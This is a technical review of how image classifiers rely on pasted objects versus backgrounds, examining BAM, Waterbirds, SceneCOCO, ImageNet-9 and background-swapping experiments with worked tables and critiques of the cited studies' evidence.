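In balanced data, using the background alone can't lower the training error, so a network that learns the task well should come to depend on the object. The removal test confirms this for two particular networks. Without it, biases left over from ImageNet or a labeling mistake could have gone unnoticed.

Balance makes the object and scene labels independent, but the network's processing of the object can still depend on the background. The network receives a picture with no mask, so it has to separate the object's pixels from the rest, and recognising corn as background helps it do so.

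Overall accuracy can also stay high when a classifier fails on a particular combination. Each of BAM's 100 combinations has about 1% of the test images, so a classifier that missed every dog in a corn field would lose only about one percentage point of overall accuracy. With a total error of 8.9%, the object classifier could fail completely on eight combinations and label nearly everything else correctly. Testers can check for this by computing accuracy separately for each combination, or by counting each wrong answer by scene. If "bird" is a much more common mistake in bamboo forests than in bedrooms, the background is affecting the answers.

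The result also applies only to networks trained on similar data. The same ResNet-50 could learn to use the background if the background predicted the object, but it might not. Goyal and colleagues observed that when two scene classes were easy to tell apart, their classifiers tended to ignore the pasted object even if it was linked to one of the classes. A network can pass the removal test because the irrelevant part is uninformative, or because the relevant part is so easy to use that the network relies on little else.

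### The 2021 networks

Schrouff and colleagues fine-tuned their own BAM classifiers to test a new explanation method. They used a ResNet-50 and the newer EfficientNet-B3, which had ImageNet accuracies of 74.9% and 81.6% before fine-tuning. They updated the final layers first, then worked back through the blocks of convolutional layers one at a time, leaving the earliest layers with their ImageNet weights. They used Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.0001, and stopped when validation accuracy levelled off, after about one to five passes through the data. They also randomly flipped the training images and changed their contrast, brightness, hue and saturation.

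The networks reached 91% test accuracy on scenes and 80% on objects. Schrouff and colleagues don't report the two designs separately. These accuracies are 3 points lower than Yang and Kim's for scenes and 11 points lower for objects. Freezing the early layers may have contributed to the gap, since it limits how far a network can adapt to small pasted objects, but Schrouff and colleagues didn't compare training methods.

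Schrouff and colleagues state in an appendix heading that the object classifier doesn't rely on the scene background and that the scene classifier doesn't rely on the pasted object. Their evidence is one sentence citing Yang and Kim, who found that accuracy drops to chance when the relevant part of the image is missing. They don't report how accurate their own networks are when that part is removed.

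The citation is weak because it concerns networks with different training and, for the EfficientNet, a different design. It also refers to the chance-level scores, which any classifier would get on balanced images. The 93.1% on grey and the scene classifier's accuracy without objects would have been better evidence from 2019. The acknowledgements thank Yang for sharing BAM models, so the 2019 networks may have played some part in the work, but the appendix describes new fine-tuning and reports different accuracies.

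Schrouff and colleagues made a direct check on their toy dataset of coloured bars. They changed each bar's colour, recorded the largest resulting change in the output probability, and averaged these changes over the test set. For the network that judged orientation, the average was 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar measurement on BAM would have required new test images but no further training.

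Their claim is still plausible, because the networks trained on the same balanced data. But it is only an expectation about the new networks, whose lower object accuracy leaves more room for exceptions. By the earlier formula, an accuracy of 80% would allow the background alone to determine up to 22% of the answers. If the object classifier did use the bedroom on some images, an explanation method that correctly highlighted the bedroom would be marked wrong.

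### Repeating the test

The following procedure is for a classifier trained on balanced composites.

1. Split the source photographs before pasting, and save each object's mask and position.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the network on the object labels and another on the scene labels, using the same images. Repeat both runs with several random seeds.
3. For every test composite, make a copy with the object on grey, at the same size and position, and take the original scene photograph as the copy without the object.
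4. Run both networks on all three versions. Save the answer and the logits for each image, since the overall accuracies don't show which images changed.
5. Count the images that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and use both counts to calculate the standard error of the difference. Then compare the logits and break down the errors by combination.

Before looking at the results, the tester should decide how large a drop in accuracy would count as a failure. With 10,000 test images, even a drop of half a percentage point can be statistically significant but make little practical difference.

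The table below lists the main patterns for an object classifier with ten equally common labels. For a scene classifier, the second and third columns are swapped.

| Composite | Object on grey | Scene without object | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | About the same or slightly higher | About 10% | Pass: the object is enough |
| High | Much lower | About 10% | Fail: the network needs the background, or the grey disturbs it |
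| Low | High | About 10% | Fail: the network knows the objects, but real backgrounds interfere |
| Low | Low | About 10% | No verdict: the network has not learned the task |
| Any | Any | Well above 10% | Faulty images: unbalanced labels or traces of the object |

If accuracy on grey is much lower, the tester can repeat the test with other plain fills. Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy on the object alone varied little between black, white and random noise, so a large difference between fills would suggest that the fill is partly responsible for the drop. If accuracy is equally low on all of them, it is more likely that the network depends on the background, though it may still perform poorly on any background that doesn't look like a real place.

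## Training on confounded images and measuring the effect of the object or the background

Using the wrong part of an image doesn't help a network predict the label on balanced composites. To test whether the network will use that part when it does help, researchers have to correlate objects with scenes in the training data. They choose what share of the images with each label will contain a given object or background. For example, they might paste a dog into 95% of the photographs of one kind of scene and 5% of another, then fine-tune a scene classifier on the result.

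After training, the tester varies the object and scene independently. The tester can show the classifier each scene with and without the dog and measure how much its output changes. Alternatively, the tester can collect images of every combination of object and scene, including the rare ones, and compute the accuracy for each, which shows how often relying on the object or background causes mistakes.

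### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues call the average movement of the output the causal concept effect. Let f(I) be the classifier's output for an image I, such as the probability of "bathroom", and let C be 1 if the image contains the object and 0 if it doesn't. The effect is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where E stands for the average over images. The "do" means that somebody sets the value of C instead of merely observing it. For do(C = 1), the tester pastes the object into every scene photograph, whatever its label. For do(C = 0), the tester uses the same photographs without the object. Since nothing else changes, any difference between the two averages comes from pasting the object.

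Without the "do", the formula becomes the plain difference,

E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0],

which compares images that happen to contain the object with images that happen not to. In a confounded dataset, these images also show different scenes.

A dataset might contain 1,000 images of bathrooms and 1,000 of showers, with the object in 990 of the bathroom images and 10 of the shower images. A classifier that ignores the object might give "bathroom" a probability of 1 for every bathroom and 0 for every shower. Its average output would be 0.99 over the images with the object and 0.01 over those without it. The plain difference between these averages would be 0.98, but the causal concept effect would be zero because the object never affects the output.

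A classifier that uses only the presence or absence of the object, and correctly estimates the probability of a bathroom, also outputs 0.99 with the object and 0.01 without it. Its plain difference is again 0.98, but its causal concept effect is 0.98 as well. The plain difference is 0.98 for any classifier whose average output in each group matches the true share of bathrooms in that group, so it only reproduces the correlation in the data. Some concept-based explanation methods have a similar flaw.

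Unlike an object such as a dog, a background can't be absent from a picture, so the tester measures its effect by comparing two different backgrounds behind the same object.

The causal concept effect can still miss reliance, because it averages changes in both directions. If pasting a dog raised the output by 0.3 on half of the images and lowered it by 0.3 on the other half, the effect would be zero. Averaging the absolute changes as well would reveal these changes. The effect also depends on how the object is added to the image, because a pasted object hides part of the room and the measurement includes any change this causes.

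### Bathrooms, showers and one pasted object

For their experiment on composites, Goyal and colleagues hand-picked bathroom and shower as the two most easily confused scene classes. They pasted a single object into some of the images, always at the same size and in the same place. They then took a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 365 scene classes in Places and fine-tuned it to choose between the two rooms. They repeated this for four different links between object and room.

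In the table below, "gap in the data" is the difference in the share of bathrooms between images with and without the object, assuming equally many bathrooms and showers. A perfect room classifier would produce this same plain difference.

| Bathrooms / showers with the object | Causal concept effect | Plain difference | Gap in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.791 | 0.90 |
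| 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.841 | 0.98 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The effects are for the "bathroom" output. With only two labels, the effect on "shower" has the same size and the opposite sign.

The plain difference overstates the effect in every row, by between 0.10 and 0.19. The relative error is largest for the weakest link, where the plain difference of 0.23 is almost twice the true effect. Even so, the networks relied on the object. If a classifier saw only the object and reported the correct odds, its effect would equal the gap in the data. The measured effects are 65%, 67% and 71% of that gap for the three symmetrical links, and 51% for the 99/50 link.

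The 99/50 link is less obvious than the others, because half of the showers contain the object too. With 1,000 rooms of each kind, the counts are:

| | Bathrooms | Showers | Share of bathrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 990 | 500 | 66% |
| Object absent | 10 | 500 | 2% |

The room is a bathroom in only about two thirds of the images with the object, but a shower in 98% of the images without it, so the object's absence is a far better clue than its presence. A network that predicted "bathroom" whenever the object was present and "shower" otherwise would be right on 1,490 of the 2,000 images, or 74.5%. A tester who only looked for objects that raise a label's score could easily overlook a network's reliance on the object's absence.

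Goyal and colleagues chose confusable rooms because the causal concept effect was zero for scenes that were easy to tell apart. They give no figures for those scenes, but probability suggests a possible reason. Within each class, the maker adds the object to rooms chosen at random, so an ideal classifier would multiply the odds from the room by the odds from the object. The next table shows how much the object would change that classifier's output.

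| Odds from the room alone | 60/40 link | 95/5 link | 99/1 link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

A strong correlation between object and label can have almost no effect on a classifier's output when the room is easy to classify. If the room alone favors one label by 10,000 to 1, even a 99/1 correlation changes the output by only 0.01. When the room is ambiguous, the object determines the output.

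Real networks may not weigh evidence this way. The effect of 0.13 for the 60/40 link is high by this standard, since it would require most rooms to be nearly ambiguous. The network may have given the object more weight than the 60/40 link justified, or the object may have changed the output by hiding part of the room. A training run with the object in half of the bathrooms and half of the showers would have helped separate these explanations, but Goyal and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report how much the effects vary between training runs.

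The tester can measure the true effect here because every room exists with and without the object. For photographs that can't be edited this cleanly, Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, to produce such pairs. When it generated both images from scratch, all four estimates fell within about 0.06 of the true effect. When they compared a real photograph with a regenerated version, the estimates for the 95/5 and 99/1 links were 0.262 and 0.345, at most half the true effect.

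### A dog in one to ten kinds of scene

For their dog series, Yang and Kim used ten training sets of 10,000 composites each, labeled by scene. In the first set, every bamboo forest image contained a dog and no other scene did. Each later set added dogs to every image of one more scene class. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on each set, then tested it on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

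| Scene classes with a dog | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% | 19 points |
| 2 | 98% | 77% | 21 points |
| 3 | 96% | 81% | 15 points |
| 4 | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| 5 | 96% | 78% | 18 points |
| 6 | 95% | 81% | 14 points |
| 7 | 92% | 93% | −1 point |
| 8 | 93% | 93% | 0 points |
| 9 | 92% | 93% | −1 point |
| 10 | 95% | 93% | 2 points |

The drop looks more like a step between six and seven classes containing dogs than the general decrease Yang and Kim describe. If they kept a tenth of each set for testing, each accuracy comes from about 100 images of bamboo forests, and 78% has a standard error of about 4 points. The differences among the first six rows could therefore easily be chance. The rise in accuracy without the dog, from an average of 78% to 93%, is much too large to be chance.

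The network in the last row serves as a control. Every scene in its training set contained a dog, yet removing the dog lowered its performance by only 2 points. A lack of training images of forests without dogs is therefore unlikely to explain the drops of 14 to 21 points in the first six rows.

A step is also less surprising given that the test removes the dog. In all of the first nine sets, a missing dog rules out bamboo forest completely, whether one class contains dogs or nine do. Adding dogs to more classes weakens only the evidence from a dog's presence, which identifies the scene when only bamboo forests contain dogs but narrows it to seven classes when seven contain them.

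A network that takes the missing dog as evidence against bamboo forest has to prefer one of the classes that never had dogs, and there are fewer of these each time another class receives dogs. If the seventh class to receive dogs was the one that looks most like a bamboo forest, the remaining classes may all have looked too different for the network to choose them. Counting the wrong answers by class would test this explanation, but Yang and Kim report only the accuracies. Without a second series that adds dogs to the classes in another order, there is no reason to treat seven out of ten as a general threshold.

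Although only one class had dogs in training, the network recognised 78% of the forests without dogs. It would have recognised almost none if it had relied on the dog alone. It used both the dog and the forest, and the forest was enough for most images. The opposite test would be to paste a dog into a bedroom and count how often the network's answer changes to "bamboo forest". That would measure how much adding a dog affects the answer, which the removal test does not show.

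### Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, the most widely used confounded dataset, the bird determines the label and the background is the misleading clue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset by cutting birds out of CUB, a collection of bird photographs with species labels and masks, and pasting them onto photographs from Places. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

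In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test set, half of each kind are on water and half are on land, so the background doesn't predict the kind of bird. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the training counts, and *ExMap* (2024) lists the test counts.

| | Training images | Test images |
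|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, and a test set with the same proportions would contain too few to measure accuracy on this group. Sagawa and colleagues made the images themselves, so they could enlarge the group in the test set. When they report average accuracy, however, they weight the four combinations of bird and background by their shares in the training set. A classifier that used only the background would then average 95%, so they also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations.

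They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways. The last row of the table is the hypothetical background-only classifier.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Background only | 95.0% | 0% |

After a single pass through the training data, the network classified images almost entirely by their background. After 300 passes with the same settings, it labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group. The average accuracies differ by less than 4 points, while the worst-group accuracies range from 6.7% to 60.0%.

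*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) gives accuracies for all four combinations. Its model works from segments it selects from the image, unlike a plain fine-tuned network. The experiment compared the normal input with two altered versions on 1,000 random test images. One version kept only the selected segments, which should mostly cover the bird, and the other kept only the rest of the image. Both filled the removed areas with the image's average colour.

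| | Normal input | Selected segments only | Rest of the picture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.6% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| Landbird on water | 70.5% | 78.1% | 30.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 77.0% | 84.1% | 34.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 98.2% | 89.3% | 97.3% |

Removing the background lowered accuracy by about 9 points on images where the background matched the bird and raised it by 7 to 8 points on images where it didn't. Average accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 84.1% because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. This is the pattern to expect from a classifier that uses both the bird and the background.

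The last column is an imperfect measurement of the background's effect. With the selected segments removed, the model classified 90.6% of the land pictures that had contained a landbird as "landbird", but only 65.5% of those that had contained a waterbird. Both groups have the same kinds of background, so part of the bird, or at least its outline, probably remained in the pictures.

Roder and Schweighofer measured how much the exceptions contribute to training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the full training set, then repeated this without the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, which make up 5% of the training images. Over five runs, the mean worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. Unweighted accuracy over the whole test set fell from 93.6% to 68.4%. Using only the background would give 50%.

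Later datasets have kept this proportion or removed the mismatched images. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) uses BG-COCO, a set of cat and dog images in which each animal is linked to a type of background and 5% of the images are mismatched. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests on versions of Waterbirds in which 95% or 100% of the images have matching backgrounds. At 100%, some methods for reducing reliance on the background fail because they need mismatched images to learn from.

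### SceneCOCO and the advantage of many classes

With only two labels, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. If a classifier labels a landbird on water as a waterbird, it may have relied on the water or misjudged the bird itself, because either mistake gives the only wrong label available. The tester has to use other images, such as landbirds on land or birds without a background, to estimate how often the classifier misjudges the bird.

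SceneCOCO, from *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors*, avoids this problem by linking ten objects to ten scenes, such as boats to beaches. If a classifier labels a dog on a beach as a boat, it probably relied on the background, whereas labeling the dog as a horse is more likely an ordinary mistake.

The maker controls how strongly objects and scenes are linked by setting a "bias degree", the share of images that show an object in its assigned scene. The other images get a random scene. Training uses two sets at once, one with a bias degree of 90% and the other with a value between 50% and 80%. The test set has a bias degree of zero. The experiments ran ten times with new random pairings of objects and scenes, so the results don't depend on one unusually easy or hard pair.

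Test accuracy fell as the bias degree of the second training set rose, both with ordinary training and with all six of the compared methods meant to make networks more robust. When scenes carried no information about the objects, ordinary training reached about 64%, and a network trained on images from the test distribution reached only about 67%. The pictures are small, and the objects are hard to recognise.

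The background was therefore a better clue than the object during training. A classifier using only the background would be right on 73% of the training images when the second set has a bias degree of 50%, and on 86.5% when it has 80%, assuming that a random scene can also be the assigned one. Both figures exceed the network's 64% accuracy on new images using the object alone. Yang and Kim's object classifier did much better on BAM, so the same bias degree might do less damage there.

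### Link strength, task difficulty and pretraining

The bathroom experiment gives the clearest evidence on how the strength of the link changes the effect, because Goyal and colleagues kept the rooms and the object the same and changed only the shares. The effect rose from 0.13 to 0.604 and then 0.694. For their coloured bars, there was no effect at a 90/10 split, but the effect was 0.47 at 98/2 and 0.58 at 99/1.

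Which mismatched images a network trains on can matter as much as how many there are, however. *Mind the Tail* (2026) describes training on subsets of Waterbirds. Ordinary random subsets gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, while random subsets with a larger share of mismatched images, 18.8%, gave 63.7%. With the number of images from each combination unchanged, choosing difficult examples lowered the accuracy to 52.2%, while choosing easy ones gave 64.0%.

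Worst-group accuracy also depends on the training recipe. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on Waterbirds for standard training and 80.7% with data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images. But Roder and Schweighofer found that heavier augmentation, including blending different training images, made no clear difference when the training set included the exceptions and lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9% when it didn't. Worst-group accuracies from different papers are therefore comparable only if the recipes match.

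How much a network uses a given link seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. A 60/40 split had an effect of 0.13 for the confusable rooms and none for the bars, whose orientation is easy to see. This comparison is only suggestive because the networks and images also differ. With a 99/50 split, however, the bars had the larger effect, 0.39 against 0.328. Roder and Schweighofer's results on Spawrious, the generated pictures of four dog breeds, are better evidence. In three versions of the dataset, each breed has 90% of its training images in its own setting and 10% in a setting that all breeds share. The versions differ only in which breeds appear in which settings in training and testing. Standard training had worst-group accuracies of 89.1%, 71.7% and 34.5% on the three versions.

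An easy task does not fully prevent a network from relying on the pasted object. Bamboo forest is a distinctive scene, yet removing the dog lowered the accuracy of Yang and Kim's network by up to 21 points. Every bamboo forest in their training set contained a dog, whereas Goyal and colleagues always left at least 1% of exceptions. Yang and Kim's network had also been pretrained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 labels include more than 100 dog breeds, so it could already recognise dogs before it was trained on composites. Goyal and colleagues started from a network pretrained on Places, where the labels are scenes. Pretraining that teaches a network to recognise dogs could make the dog an easier clue to adopt, and pretraining on scenes could make that clue less necessary.

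Results from models that were not fine-tuned on the composites leave this question open. Roder and Schweighofer tested CLIP on Waterbirds by comparing each picture with the names of the two classes. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.5%, although it had never trained on the dataset's 95% link between bird type and background. On Spawrious, the same model scored between 79.6% and 92.4%. CLIP may have learned to associate water with waterbirds in its original training, or it may have had trouble with the word "landbird", which is much rarer than a Spawrious class name such as "corgi". There is more direct evidence that Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, relies on the background. It reached 70.6% on Waterbirds when the prompt told it to ignore the background, and did much worse without that instruction.

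A tester could isolate the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning one network design on the bathroom images, starting from either Places or ImageNet weights. The tester would need several runs from each starting point, with the same links and test pairs.

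## Swapping backgrounds behind the same object in trained classifiers

Most classifiers in use were trained on photographs that weren't arranged for a test. A tester usually doesn't know how often, for example, airplanes appeared in front of buildings in the training data, and can't retrain the network with different proportions. But the tester can paste the same object onto several backgrounds, run the trained classifier on each picture and compare the outputs.

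Swapping backgrounds measures how much a classifier relies on the background, but doesn't show how that reliance arose. If a classifier misses airplanes in front of buildings, its training data may have contained few such photographs, or a grey fuselage may be hard to separate from a grey wall. The tester also needs a baseline, because any two backgrounds differ in colour, light and detail, so almost every swap changes the output a little, and pasting itself degrades the image somewhat. Researchers have chosen different baselines, so their figures are hard to compare directly.

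### The ImageNet-9 gap

In 2020, *Noise or Signal* introduced a simple measure based on two of the pasted versions of ImageNet-9:

gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random-class backgrounds.

A same-class background for a bird comes from another photograph of a bird. The table shows results for two network designs, each trained once on all of ImageNet and once on only the ImageNet photographs in the nine classes.

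| | ResNet-50, all of ImageNet | ResNet-50, nine classes | Wide ResNet-50, all of ImageNet | Wide ResNet-50, nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Same-class backgrounds | 82.3% | 89.9% | 81.7% | 90.6% |
| Random-class backgrounds | 76.3% | 75.6% | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| Gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points | 8.7 points | 12.6 points |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% | 20.7% | 45.1% |

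The two ResNet-50s are almost equally accurate on the original photographs, but one's gap is more than twice the other's. Across all the designs tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes.

The same-class version is an important baseline. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 19.9 points between the original photographs and the random-class backgrounds, but it had already lost 13.9 of them on same-class backgrounds. A tester who compared only the originals with the random-class pictures would attribute all 19.9 points to the background's class, which accounts for only 6.0.

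The gap slightly understates the effect of a wrong background, because a background class drawn at random from nine matches the object's class in a ninth of the pictures. If s is the accuracy on same-class backgrounds and w the accuracy on wrong-class ones, the gap is s − (s/9 + 8w/9), or (8/9)(s − w). A gap of 14.3 points therefore corresponds to a difference in accuracy of about 16.1 points between same-class and wrong-class backgrounds.

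It isn't clear why training on all of ImageNet made the gap smaller. One possible reason is that its labels are narrower, so a network has to rely on the animal to tell two similar breeds apart. But training with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs of the same classes made no noticeable difference. Training on random-class composites raised accuracy on random-class backgrounds by 17.3 points, and the network's accuracy then varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test versions that contained the object. However, this training lowered accuracy on the original photographs.

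Networks trained only on backgrounds reached 40–50% accuracy, but some of this may come from the filled boxes, which could still show the object's size and so give a clue to its class. A network trained on objects over black, with no real backgrounds, still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

Researchers in the same study also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the network answer with the background's class. Such a search can succeed even if most backgrounds are harmless. If it covered 4,000 backgrounds, each with an independent 0.05% chance of misleading the network about a given object, about 86% of the objects would have at least one background that worked. The success of single backgrounds is better evidence of a strong effect, since one picture of an insect's surroundings made the network label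 up to 52% of the other objects "insect".

The study also estimates that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. The figure includes every image that a network labelled correctly with its original background but wrongly with a background from a random class. Some of those failures will be due to the pasting, so 35% is probably too high.

The more accurate ImageNet networks tended to do better on backgrounds alone, but they also tended to have smaller gaps, meaning that the wrong background misled them less often. The study tested networks available in 2020, the best of which reached about 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

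### Finding the hardest pairing

In ImageNet-9, the background behind a bird changes from image to image. In the November 2026 study of COCO composites, Li instead assigned each of the eight object labels a different one of the eight background labels. One such assignment puts every truck on the sea and every airplane on a building. There are 8! = 40,320 possible assignments, and Li looked for the one on which classifiers are least accurate.

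The worst of 40,320 pairings will look bad partly by chance, so Li chose it with one set of classifiers and tested it with another. The 40 ImageNet classifiers each came from a different family of network designs, and their ImageNet accuracies ranged from 63.1% to 88.9%. Li sorted them by accuracy, grouped them in twos, and flipped a coin to assign one of each two to choosing the pairing and the other to testing it. To reduce the 1,000 ImageNet labels to eight objects, Li added up the probabilities of all the labels that belong to each object, such as all the dog breeds, and took the object with the highest sum as the answer.

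In the choosing half, every object was first scored on every background and on plain grey. The table shows by how many percentage points each background changed that half's average accuracy compared with grey.

| | Sky | Tree | Concrete wall | Grass | Snow | Sea | Building | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −12.1 | −13.3 | −21.0 | −18.9 | −12.2 | −9.4 | −14.6 | −12.1 |
| Bus | −6.4 | −3.7 | −16.0 | −13.3 | −4.1 | −9.7 | −13.9 | −6.0 |
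| Dog | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −2.1 | 0.2 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −2.3 | −14.8 | −18.9 | −10.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 | −1.3 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −14.1 | −2.0 | −23.9 | −20.3 | −23.7 | −13.5 | −8.0 |
| Airplane | −5.5 | −39.4 | −26.9 | −44.1 | −30.2 | −36.5 | −51.3 | −4.2 |
| Horse | −3.5 | −0.8 | −14.5 | −9.0 | −10.7 | −8.6 | −13.8 | −2.9 |
| Train | −2.1 | −3.3 | 1.0 | −3.6 | −3.1 | −3.8 | 1.3 | −1.8 |

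Scores for airplanes drop on every background except sky and clouds, while scores for dogs change little on any background. The scoring method may explain part of this difference, because it adds up the probabilities of all the labels in a category. ImageNet has far more dog breeds than kinds of airplane, so when a network is unsure and spreads its probability over many labels, the total for "dog" rises most.

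Finding the hardest pairing means picking one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as low as possible. If e(f, b) is the entry for object f and background b, and π(f) is the background that a pairing gives to f, the hardest pairing minimises

Σ e(f, π(f)), summed over the eight objects.

Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Taking the worst background for each object doesn't solve it, because several objects may have the same worst background. Three objects and three backgrounds from the table are enough to show this.

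| | Concrete wall | Snow | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −21.0 | −12.2 | −12.1 |
| Bus | −16.0 | −4.1 | −6.0 |
| Horse | −14.5 | −10.7 | −2.9 |

All three objects do worst on the concrete wall, but only one can have it. There are six pairings.

| Car | Bus | Horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Snow | Clouds | −28.0 |
| Wall | Clouds | Snow | −37.7 |
| Snow | Wall | Clouds | −31.1 |
| Snow | Clouds | Wall | −32.7 |
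| Clouds | Wall | Snow | −38.8 |
| Clouds | Snow | Wall | −30.7 |

The largest single loss is for the car on the wall, so a greedy search would start there and end at a total of −37.7. The hardest pairing totals −38.8 and puts the bus on the wall instead. Moving the car from the wall to clouds reduces its loss by 8.9 points, but moving the bus from clouds to the wall increases its loss by 10.0. The average total over the six pairings is −33.2, so the hardest pairing lowers accuracy by (38.8 − 33.2) / 3, or about 1.9 points, compared with a random pairing.

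Li used a computer to check every pairing for all eight objects. Car, bus and horse have the same backgrounds as in the small example. The next table shows each object's background and its drop in accuracy relative to random pairings in the testing half, which used 1,600 new photographs.

| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Drop on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 22.9 points |
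| Truck | Sea | 13.9 points |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 6.9 points |
| Cat | Grass | 6.4 points |
| Horse | Snow | 2.6 points |
| Dog | Sky | 1.3 points |
| Train | Tree | 0.2 points |
| Car | Clouds | −1.8 points |

On these photographs, the testing half averaged 50.3% accuracy over 200 random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing, a drop of 6.6 points. The average covers 14 of the 20 classifiers, because Li left out those whose accuracy changed too much from pasting alone. Resampling the photographs gave a lower bound of 4.2 points on the drop, above the 3-point minimum Li had set in advance for a drop to count. On another 1,600 photographs, the drop was 7.1 points.

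This result depends on the new photographs. On the photographs used to choose the pairing, the drop was 7.4 points, but its lower bound was only 1.3 points after Li allowed for the search over 40,320 candidates.

Two pairings, airplane on building and truck on sea, account for about 70% of the drop. Li removed these two objects and two backgrounds and searched again. The hardest pairing of the other six objects with the remaining backgrounds lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on the new photographs and 3.2 on the further set, with lower bounds of 0.6 and 0.8. The effect is probably real, but too small to meet the 3-point standard with confidence.

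Rarity doesn't explain these two combinations well. In COCO, 2% of the images with a truck also show the sea, but 37% of the images with an airplane also show a building, presumably because many were taken at airports. The classifiers learned from ImageNet and other collections, where the shares may differ. It may also matter that a building is evidence for other labels on the list, such as "bus" and "car". A tester could check this by counting how often the classifiers gave each wrong answer.

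The hardest pairing clearly lowered accuracy but hardly changed the ranking of the classifiers. In 79 of the 91 possible comparisons between the 14 classifiers, one classifier was reliably ahead over all 64 combinations. None of these leads reversed on the hardest pairing by Li's criterion, which requires the former leader to be behind by more than 2 points even at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to it. A few pairs did change places by a less strict standard. The classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy had the largest drops, so the hardest pairing mostly widened existing differences.

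Classifiers trained on more data had a smaller drop. In the testing half, the drop on the new photographs was 7.2 points for the 15 classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet set and 4.6 points for the five trained on more data, both measured from the average over all 64 combinations. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because one group has only five classifiers and the classifiers also differ in design.

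A full search may be unnecessary. When Li used the hardest of the 200 random pairings instead of the hardest of all 40,320, the drop in accuracy was only 1.2 points smaller, a difference that could be chance. The result also depended little on which classifiers were used to choose the pairing. Across 200 other ways of splitting the classifiers in half, the pairing chosen using one half lowered the other half's accuracy by 5.8 to 7.6 points, and it always placed airplanes on building backgrounds and trucks on sea backgrounds.

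### Accuracy as the background becomes less related

Li treated backgrounds as separate categories. For ImageNet-OOC1k, also from November 2026, Bersch and colleagues placed backgrounds on a scale by how well they suit an object. Each inpainted background keeps the label of the object removed from it. The team defined the distance between a pasted object and a background as the distance between their labels.

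They computed the distance from the networks themselves. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each label, and the network scores a label by multiplying its activations by those weights. If two lists point in nearly the same direction, the same pictures get high scores for both labels. For weight lists uᵢ and uⱼ, the distance is

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|),

which is 0 when the lists point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues did this for ten networks, put each network's distances on a common scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and averaged the results. For each background they then sorted all the labels by distance. If the removed object was a hen, other birds come first in this ranking.

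The scale measures how far the new object is from the old one and accounts for the scene only through the old object. A sofa with a dog removed from it counts as a "dog" background, so a pasted wolf would be closer to it on this scale than a pasted cushion would.

All 35 classifiers tested became less accurate as the distance grew. From the 25 nearest ranks to the 25 farthest, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, and by 14.5 on average. Straight lines fitted to each classifier's results had a median slope of −0.93 points per 100 ranks.

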